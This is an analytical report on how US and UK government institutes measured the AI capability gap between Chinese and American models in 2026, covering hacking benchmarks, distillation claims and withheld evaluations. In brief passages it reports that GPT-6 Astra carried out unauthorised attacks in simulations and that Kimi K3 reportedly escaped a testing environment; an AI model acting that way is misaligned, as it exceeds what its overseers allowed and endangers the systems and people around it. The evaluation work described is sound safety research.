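| Stanford HAI, March 2026 data | Human votes on pairs of answers | 2.7% (39 Arena points) |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | DeepSeek's own reading of its reasoning scores | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro's ability, with five domains weighted equally | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's ability, on a changed set of benchmarks | About 6 months |
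| The Straits Times, October 2026 | LiveBench scores | 3% (2.3 points) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Capabilities Index, average lag | 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | A forecast of the effect of new restrictions | Up to 9 months |

### Did CAISI tilt the result?

After the V4 evaluation, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the two countries widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it staying about the same. The suspicion is reasonable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but it has to be tested against what CAISI did.

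One complaint, about secrecy, applies to only two of the nine benchmarks. The other seven were public, although The Decoder wrote of V4's results in "private testing", which could give the impression that outsiders had no access to the tests. The two that CAISI named as held out were PortBench, which it built, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI later listed CTF-Archive-Diamond as public, though it is easy to mistake for a third held-out benchmark because CAISI built it and discussed it alongside the other two. PortBench is the only one of the nine for which outsiders must rely entirely on CAISI's word. Even if PortBench is excluded, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 39 in hacking.

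"Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. If any leaked, American developers were better placed to benefit, because an evaluator normally has to send the tasks to the developer's servers to test a closed model, whereas CAISI ran V4 on machines it controlled. Nobody has shown that a leak occurred.

The hacking score is the weakest number in the evaluation. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its performance on the rest. The method is legitimate, but it assumes that the remaining challenges would be hard or easy for V4 in the same way as for other models. CAISI did not publish the sample size. Two months later it reprinted the 32 per cent figure without a margin of error, although it gave one for every other score in the table.

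Correcting this weakness in the measurement would not close the gap. If V4's true hacking score were 10 points higher, V4 would still be behind Opus 4.6 and 29 points behind GPT-5.5. Leaving hacking out would have reduced GPT-5.5's average lead from 20 points across all five domains to 15 across the other four. V4's poor result in UK AISI's simulated network attack also suggests that it really is weaker at hacking.

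CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, which is its main defence against the suspicion that it ran many tests and kept the ones V4 failed. It did not point to a list published beforehand, so outsiders have to take its word, but five of the nine benchmarks had already appeared in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. In charts contrasting its findings with DeepSeek's, however, CAISI plotted benchmarks from its set on which V4 lagged and left out the mathematics contests, where V4 was nearly level. The full table was on the same page, so a careful reader could correct the impression.

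CAISI also checked that it was running V4 properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA. This rules out a gross error in the set-up but does not test the agent scaffold, since GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions.

### Results that favoured the Chinese side

In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's costs with those of a single American model and found the American model cheaper. In 2026 it compared DeepSeek's V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more.

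CAISI compared DeepSeek with only one American model, which is weak support for a general claim about cost. Its filter on token prices is also questionable, because the price per token does not determine the cost of a whole job. But limiting the comparison to an American model with low prices made it harder for DeepSeek to come out cheaper. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the result excludes money spent on failures.

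CAISI has given other Chinese models mixed reviews. In December 2025 it called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release and a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Some of the scores fit that second judgement. Both models solved 40 per cent of the Cybench hacking exercises, and on SWE-bench Verified Kimi scored 56 per cent against V3.1's 55, with GPT-5 at 63 and Opus 4 at 67. But Kimi scored 51 per cent against V3.1's 37 on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, and its 93 per cent on the SMT mathematics contest was the best of all seven models, ahead of GPT-5.

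In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. It found that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. CAISI had announced a lag of eight months only two months earlier, so an agency intent on showing a widening American lead would have had little reason to publish these results.

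However, much of the apparent two-month gain may come from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they shared. The exception was hacking, where GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of the tasks and V4 Pro an estimated 32. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on a web browser's code. A tester biased against Chinese models would have kept ARC-AGI-2, but the change means that the figures of eight and six months do not form a trend.

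One choice in the July evaluation did favour the American models. CAISI tested their capabilities with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, so that the models would not refuse hacking tasks. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but ordinary customers cannot buy those versions. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to test the model's safeguards. A criminal choosing between the models might therefore find a smaller gap than the one in CAISI's capability scores.

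### Who needs a large gap, and who a small one

Supporters of American export controls have used a large gap as proof that the controls work. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, McGuire argued that V4 gave no evidence that China was catching up. He quoted DeepSeek's own estimate of a gap of three to six months and considered it broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. His contribution appeared under a heading stating that the controls were working. Lea, however, thought his figure of 3 per cent raised questions about whether the controls were useful. Neither figure can show whether the controls work, because nobody has measured how large the gap would be without them.

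In September 2026 the size of the gap also became part of an argument about slowing AI down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to moderate the speed of progress. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because if they slowed further, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible. Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong.

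On Amodei's reasoning, a difference of a few months could determine how much slowing is safe. Suppose American developers work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers work at the Americans' former pace. The Americans would lose six months, so an eight-month lead would shrink to two months, while a four-month lead would become a two-month lag. This calculation requires a gap measured in time, so it can't use Stanford's 2.7 per cent or Bloomberg's 3 per cent.

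The gap that matters for a slowdown is how long Chinese developers would take to reach the present American level. Most published figures instead measure how long ago American models reached the present Chinese level. They also compare released models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer than the public one, unless Chinese developers hold models back for as long. If Chinese developers depend partly on distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

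Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied that a better measurement would not resolve the argument, because nobody has specified how large a lead would be enough. People she met in Washington told her that the United States needed stricter export controls and measures against distillation to feel comfortable about pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, none of them had a clear answer. She observed that for a year evaluations had placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators continued to describe China as catching up or even winning.

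Qian attributes this to what she calls the "but China" bundle, a set of Chinese advantages that people cite whenever the benchmarks look reassuring. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI computing. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. She concludes that such advantages would matter little during a limited slowdown, and that the need to get further ahead first will become a permanent argument against regulation.

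Amodei's position is more definite than Qian allows in one respect. His rule that the United States may slow down by no more than its lead gives a number once somebody has measured the lead. A lead of eight months would permit some slowing at once, so a government that follows the rule could begin on the figures CAISI and Epoch have already published. Qian's criticism applies better to his other aim, keeping the lead as large as possible, which has no upper limit, like the US Air Force's claim in 1960 that Moscow would never be content with deterrence. A government that insists on the largest possible lead before slowing down can treat eight months, or even 14, as too few.

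## Kimi K3, July 2026: one model, opposite conclusions

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The next day David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, cited the model as a sign that the United States could lose the AI race. By 25 July he was citing a government test of the same model as a sign that the United States was ahead, and he recommended light regulation both times.

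### Thirty-five benchmarks, none of them on hacking

Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. The 19 wins over Sol are weak evidence that K3 is the better model. If the two were equally good and the benchmarks were independent, K3 would still win at least 19 more than a third of the time.

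Twelve of the benchmarks covered vision, twelve agents, eight coding, and three knowledge and reasoning. None covered hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, and scaling01 saw no serious mathematics among them. The lack of mathematics probably helped K3. In Epoch AI's first results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

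In its launch post, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Moonshot claimed "frontier-level performance" for K3 but acknowledged that it still trailed the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot was more careful than many of the people who repeated its results, as DeepSeek had been about its training cost.

The most widely reported result came from votes on Arena, where K3 took first place for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). It led in six of seven categories and came second to Fable 5 in games. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) added that K3 had tied with Sol in Arena's broader text ranking, but noted that the model had been available for only a few hours and that nobody outside Moonshot could yet run it on their own machines.

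### Friday 17 July

Sacks called K3's first place "concerning" and blamed American policy, naming bans on new data centres, state regulations and proposals for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. AI regulation was already in dispute. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, Anthropic had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should be able to block models that failed independent safety tests. The news site TNW reported that the investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cited a Bloomberg columnist's view that China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI firms, because they strengthened the firms' arguments against regulation.

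K3's scores were weak evidence for that argument. The federal approval that Sacks objected to was still a proposal, so it could not have slowed the American models that K3 had just beaten at web design. But scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because they did not know what the law would allow. If so, uncertainty about regulation helped make K3 look closer to the American frontier than it was, because the comparison covered only released models.

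Axios had been cautious earlier, but its *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was gone, though it also mentioned that American developers had stronger models on the way. Investors were already selling technology shares, and K3 gave them another reason. The Nasdaq fell 1.4 per cent that Friday, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

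On the same day, President Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai at China's main AI conference. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and warned countries against stretching the idea of national security to put their own interests first. He also promised to cooperate with developing countries through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kimi K3 suited that message well, because it was a Chinese model that anyone could download and it had just come first in an international ranking.

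### Seven weeks or five months

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that the gap between the US and China had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". He sounded less certain when he spoke to Chow (2026) for the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." The article reported that, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the US lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. It also disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

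Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its well-known index, behind Fable 5 and Sol and ahead of Opus 4.8, which had come out seven weeks earlier. scaling01 used the index to calculate that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months (five to seven weeks) behind the American frontier.

The same blogger, scaling01, found a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on a broader measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 computed a preliminary one from the results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had released. K3 scored about 155.5 points, between two American models from earlier in the year. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tasks. Agent work and short coding problems, where K3 was strong, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, whereas scaling01's calculation included FrontierMath. The longer estimate is the better guide to general ability,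 although one blogger calculated it from a handful of early scores.

Claims about K3's price also depended on the comparison. Axios reported that it cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Artificial Analysis measured the cost of finishing a task at $0.95 for K3, $1.06 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. On that measure, K3 was about 65 per cent cheaper than Fable 5 but only 10 per cent cheaper than Sol, which ranked above it.

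People who worked with K3 during its first week tended to become less impressed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, praised its "exceptionally strong scores" but noticed some brittleness. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he had a commercial reason to find fault. Semafor, which had no such reason, summed up the early technical view as "meh" in *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* and reported that K3 used far more tokens than its American rivals.

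### The joint test of 23 July

Moonshot had published no hacking results for Kimi K3. A week after the release, two government bodies, UK AISI and the US CAISI, published the results of two tests they had run in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. At the lower stages, the model reaches the faulty code and makes it crash. At the higher stages, it can freely read and change the program's memory. The top stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

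The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The exact ExploitBench percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

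| Result | GLM-5.2 (China) | Kimi K3 (China) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 did not reach full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so on almost half. Chance is unlikely to explain K3's failure. If K3 could reach full code execution on even 9 per cent of such flaws, it would fail on all 41 only about once in fifty times.

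The single complete attack is much harder to interpret. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The successful run also raises the average, because if it reached step 32 and all ten runs averaged 17, the other nine averaged just over 15. The institutes still concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once somebody directs it to and gives it access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than many real ones.

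Reporters wrote opposite headlines about the same numbers. The Decoder led with the gap between K3 and the American models, while TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the one run in ten that succeeded. Both headlines are true, but the gap matters more to a reader who wants to know which country is ahead, and the successful run matters more to a company defending its network.

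### What two tests could not cover

The institutes called their results preliminary and explained that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a few tests. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the institutes could not run the model on their own machines. They also published an overall cyber score for K3, calculated with item response theory, the statistical method CAISI had used for DeepSeek's V4. K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes disclosed this and gave K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin accounts only for chance, not for how K3 would have done at breaking encryption or attacking websites.

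As in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards, so their scores are for versions the public cannot use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The text of the assessment does not name the American models, so readers cannot tell how old they were or who was allowed to buy them.

The token limit may have held K3 back. A model that uses more tokens for each step reaches a fixed limit sooner, and UK AISI's own research has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a separate UK AISI study from a few days earlier, acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute did not tune the tests to suit them. A slight underestimate would not account for a 44-point difference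 on ExploitBench.

That separate study also gives the gap in months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both joint tests. If it would also beat GLM-5.2 on the short tasks, K3 was at most about five months behind in hacking when it came out. American models improved sharply in April, when UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, so K3 could score much lower than they did while being only a few months behind.

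UK AISI planned to give K3 the same fuller set of tests once Moonshot released the weights. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, after the release, but K3's overall score was still based on ExploitBench. As of 26 October, UK AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work* (2026), showed no fuller evaluation of K3.

### From hacking to the whole race

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the assessment publicly, and Sacks sided with him. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Sacks's post on X. He wrote that the panic over Kimi should stop, that American frontier models were still ahead, and that the gap was wider counting the laboratories' internal models. He also argued that K3's heavy token use cancelled much of its price advantage. He concluded that President Trump's light-touch regulation was working.

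The institutes had written only about hacking, so their results would have been the same even if K3 had matched the American models in every other subject. scaling01's calculation suggests that the United States did lead in general ability, so the broader claim was probably true. But Lutnick and Sacks supported it with a test of hacking alone, the skill in which Chinese models had done worst in earlier evaluations. According to the Washington Examiner's opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (27 July 2026), the Commerce Department continued to maintain that the United States led the AI race.

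Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking, while the two institutes reported only on hacking. CAISI had also tested software engineering, science and mathematics when it evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The hosting arrangements are a plausible reason for the narrower range in July, and hacking is a natural priority for a security institute. Nobody has shown that either institute chose the subject to make K3 look weak.

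Sacks's two positions are consistent, since a person can believe both that America leads because its rules are light and that heavier rules would make it lose that lead. But K3 cannot be evidence for light regulation both when it looks strong and when it looks weak. If Sacks would have recommended the same policy after either result, the test did not affect his recommendation.

Others used the assessment for different purposes. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted the finding that K3's safeguards had not prevented attempts at hacking, but did not mention the gap between K3 and the American models. He added that K3 had since escaped from a testing environment. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), a Republican, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July that the United States led in the most advanced closed models, but that Chinese progress revealed "alarming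 gaps". He worried that American companies were coming to rely on Chinese models, and a weak hacking score gives a company no reason to avoid a model it wants to use for other work, such as its website.

### A copy of Claude?

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5. The Decoder reported that he also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of collecting millions of exchanges with its models to distill them.

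If the accusation is right, K3's high scores are partly an American achievement, as Axios suggested in the same article that declared the American lead gone. The Decoder then extended the argument to K3's low scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude's answers would contain plenty of good code but very few exploits. A model trained on that data would do well on ordinary benchmarks and poorly on ExploitBench, as K3 did.

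This explanation fits the hacking results, but so does the simpler one that Moonshot focused on coding and agents because customers pay for them. K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, a serious weakness that the filters do not explain, because a filter against hacking would not have kept mathematics out of Claude's answers.

The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5, which Anthropic released only 37 days before K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the start. It could have used older Claude models for longer.

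Dean Ball, who heads a policy team at OpenAI, called K3 "a very good model" and said distillation could not explain its performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI has complained about Chinese distillation, though a developer that wants lighter rules can also gain from a strong Chinese rival. Ball had previously advised the Trump White House. Building Our Future's *Build an American Third-Path for AI* describes him as allegedly the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, under which CAISI evaluates Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution went further and said K3 proved that Chinese abilities are real. That claim is too strong because nobody outside Moonshot knows what it trained K3 on, and a capable team can also copy from other models.

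A company choosing a model, or defending a network against one, faces the same K3 wherever its abilities came from. Their origin does matter for predicting the next model, because a developer that depends on answers from American models would slow down if American companies managed to cut off its access. It also matters for sanctions. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported on 23 July that the administration was making new threats amid accusations of intellectual property theft.

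### Is an ally a second opinion?

A test that two governments sign looks more trustworthy than one from the US Commerce Department alone. How much more trustworthy it is depends on whether the British would have noticed and objected to a result biased in the Americans' favour.

Suppose that each institute, working alone, has a one in five chance of using a set-up that unfairly holds a Chinese model back. If they test separately with their own tools, both will make that mistake only one time in 25. If they share a set-up, and each partner has an even chance of catching the other's mistake, one in ten joint results will still be unfair. On these assumptions, a joint test is half as likely to be unfair as one institute's test, but two separate tests that agree are much better evidence.

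GLM-5.2 has had such a pair of tests. CAISI found it level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, and UK AISI found the same on its short tasks. The two institutes work together closely, so the tests were not fully independent, but their matching results still provide more corroboration than a single K3 assessment with two signatures.

One benefit of the partnership was that neither headline result in the K3 test depended on a benchmark that CAISI had built. The network simulation belongs to UK AISI and ExploitBench to a university. The K3 assessment was also more restrained than NIST's announcement on DeepSeek, with no statement from Lutnick and no claim beyond hacking. The British may have influenced the wording, or CAISI may have become more careful. Joint authorship still did not stop Lutnick from using the result as he liked.

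Britain has its own interests here, because it is an American ally and UK AISI relies on voluntary arrangements with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models. But UK AISI has published findings that Washington and those companies had little reason to welcome. Its July study reported that open-weight models' lag in hacking had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Its earlier joint evaluations with its American counterpart, in 2024, covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two institutes did not begin working together to mark down Chinese models. UK AISI also has a good reason to refuse a slanted result, since it has a reputation for technical credibility to protect. Chatham House argues that such credibility is Britain's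 main asset in AI, and that Britain should not copy any American restrictions on Chinese models.

A larger group might dilute any one country's interests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

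The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for evaluators, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced on the day of the K3 assessment. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to decide first what they are measuring and to score every model by the same criteria. It allows that evaluators trying to find out what a model can do may need to adapt prompts and settings to that model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its limits. It says they should record every such change and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

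These rules would help with a dispute over whether K3 had a fair chance, but they do not cover the tests K3 took. The guidance leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, and the interpretation of results, which is where Lutnick and Sacks went beyond the evidence. The members plan to cover agents next. Canada's contribution to the same series, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. Naming the American models in the text of the K3 assessment would have been an easy step toward this.

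Moonshot released K3's weights, so an institute in Singapore or Shanghai can run the model on the public ExploitBench and check the 32 per cent figure. It cannot check the American figure of 76 per cent in the same way, because only the American developers can switch off their models' safeguards.

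## Who decides whether government test results are published

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared about six weeks after the first report that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. Members of Congress from both parties objected to the order, although nobody outside the government has seen its text. Between April and July 2026, CAISI also lost two people who had been chosen to lead it.

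### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The only reason a Commerce official gave was a wish to go in a different direction.

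Accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, and attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but this was later corrected. Hostility is a plausible motive, since the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused it unrestricted use of its models. Officials could also have had an ordinary objection to a recent Anthropic employee overseeing tests of the company's models, but they did not raise one publicly.

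Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Commerce spokesman confirmed the resignation and that an unnamed official said the appointment had always been temporary. In April the department had announced him as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without mentioning a short term. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason for his departure. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

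### An order that nobody has published

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

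A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* cited unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction.

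The next day, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) repeated the claim from another outlet, so it is not independent confirmation. According to Gizmodo, the *Journal* reported a "pause", but later accounts used stronger wording, with Transformer describing a stop and a congressman's letter describing a block.

In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the body six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

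| Event in 2026 | Confirmed on the record | Reported without a named source |
|---|---|---|
| April: Burns replaced | Commerce selected Fall as director | Burns's link to Anthropic was part of the reason |
| June: publication order | Nothing | The order, Cairncross's part in it, the reasons for it |
| July: Fall's departure | Fall resigned; Raman became acting director | The appointment was always temporary |
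| October and November: White House control | Nothing | Senior staff to report to White House officials |

### The case for secrecy

The *Journal*'s sources also said the order was given because officials were increasingly worried that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report could help them by describing a jailbreak that works, or an unpatched flaw that a model found during a test. A rival state would also learn how far American developers had got from results for a model that is not yet on sale.

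This is a good argument for leaving details out of a report, but a weaker one for withholding overall scores. CAISI's later conduct suggests that officials saw the difference. Its July report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 included hacking scores for Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that worried officials. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, against 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. If the government could safely publish that score there, it could presumably have published it in a report on Mythos.

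Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted the security case but still wanted results published. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, he praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or poison its training data (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which leaves the decision to the officials he was writing to.

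Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, was more critical in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) released. He asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports and changing the leadership. In one question, he overstated the public reporting by writing that it showed the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The Axios report he cited describes Fall's departure as a resignation, as Khanna himself did earlier in the letter.

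Both men valued CAISI's reports largely because they expose weaknesses in Chinese models. Neither asked specifically for reports on American ones.

### Eight months of silence on R1

Results had gone unpublished long before the June order. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls seeing CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results stayed inside the government for months, which the official blames on indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders.

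DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to this account, the government had its own measurements of the model by about 27 January, the day of the stock-market crash. Investors and politicians argued about R1 that spring using DeepSeek's figures, SemiAnalysis's estimates and OpenAI's accusations. CAISI first published results for the model on 30 September, more than eight months after its release. Nobody outside the government knows whether those results included any of the January measurements.

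The account comes from one witness, without documents, and it supports the writer's proposals for faster testing and restrictions on Chinese models. But it is first-hand, and it describes delay rather than a plot, which makes it more believable. Indecision within a department can keep a result from the public as effectively as an order to withhold it.

### Chinese models in Washington, American models in London

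The table lists the evaluations the two institutes have published on particular models or a single developer's models. It leaves out surveys that compare many models and papers on testing methods. The sources are lists kept by NIST and UK AISI, and the reports themselves.

| Date | Publisher | Models | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both, jointly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States |
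| December 2024 | Both, jointly | o1 | United States |
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China |
| November 2025 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | United States |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| April 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | United States |
| April or May 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | United States |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
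| *June 2026* | | *Reported order to CAISI* | |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Both, jointly | Kimi K3 | China |
| September 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | United States |
| October 2026 | UK AISI | Mythos 5 (study of an incident) | United States |

Two reports on Chinese models and none on an American model have appeared since the June order, but this imbalance began before the order. CAISI's last report of this kind on an American model dates from December 2024, a year and a half before the order, and all five of its model reports since Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 have been about Chinese systems. The order may still have prevented future reports on American models.

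NIST's lists are incomplete, so a missing entry doesn't prove that no report exists. For example, a mid-August list includes Kimi K3 but omits GLM-5.2. But a published evaluation of a leading American model would have attracted wide coverage, and the Associated Press said in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

The two July reports also show that the order, if it existed as reported, was not a complete ban. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, approved these two reports individually or temporarily lifted the pause. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives its release date as 17 July. The report quotes Z.ai's stock-market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. Nine days is an ordinary length for a review, and there is no evidence that anyone changed the findings.

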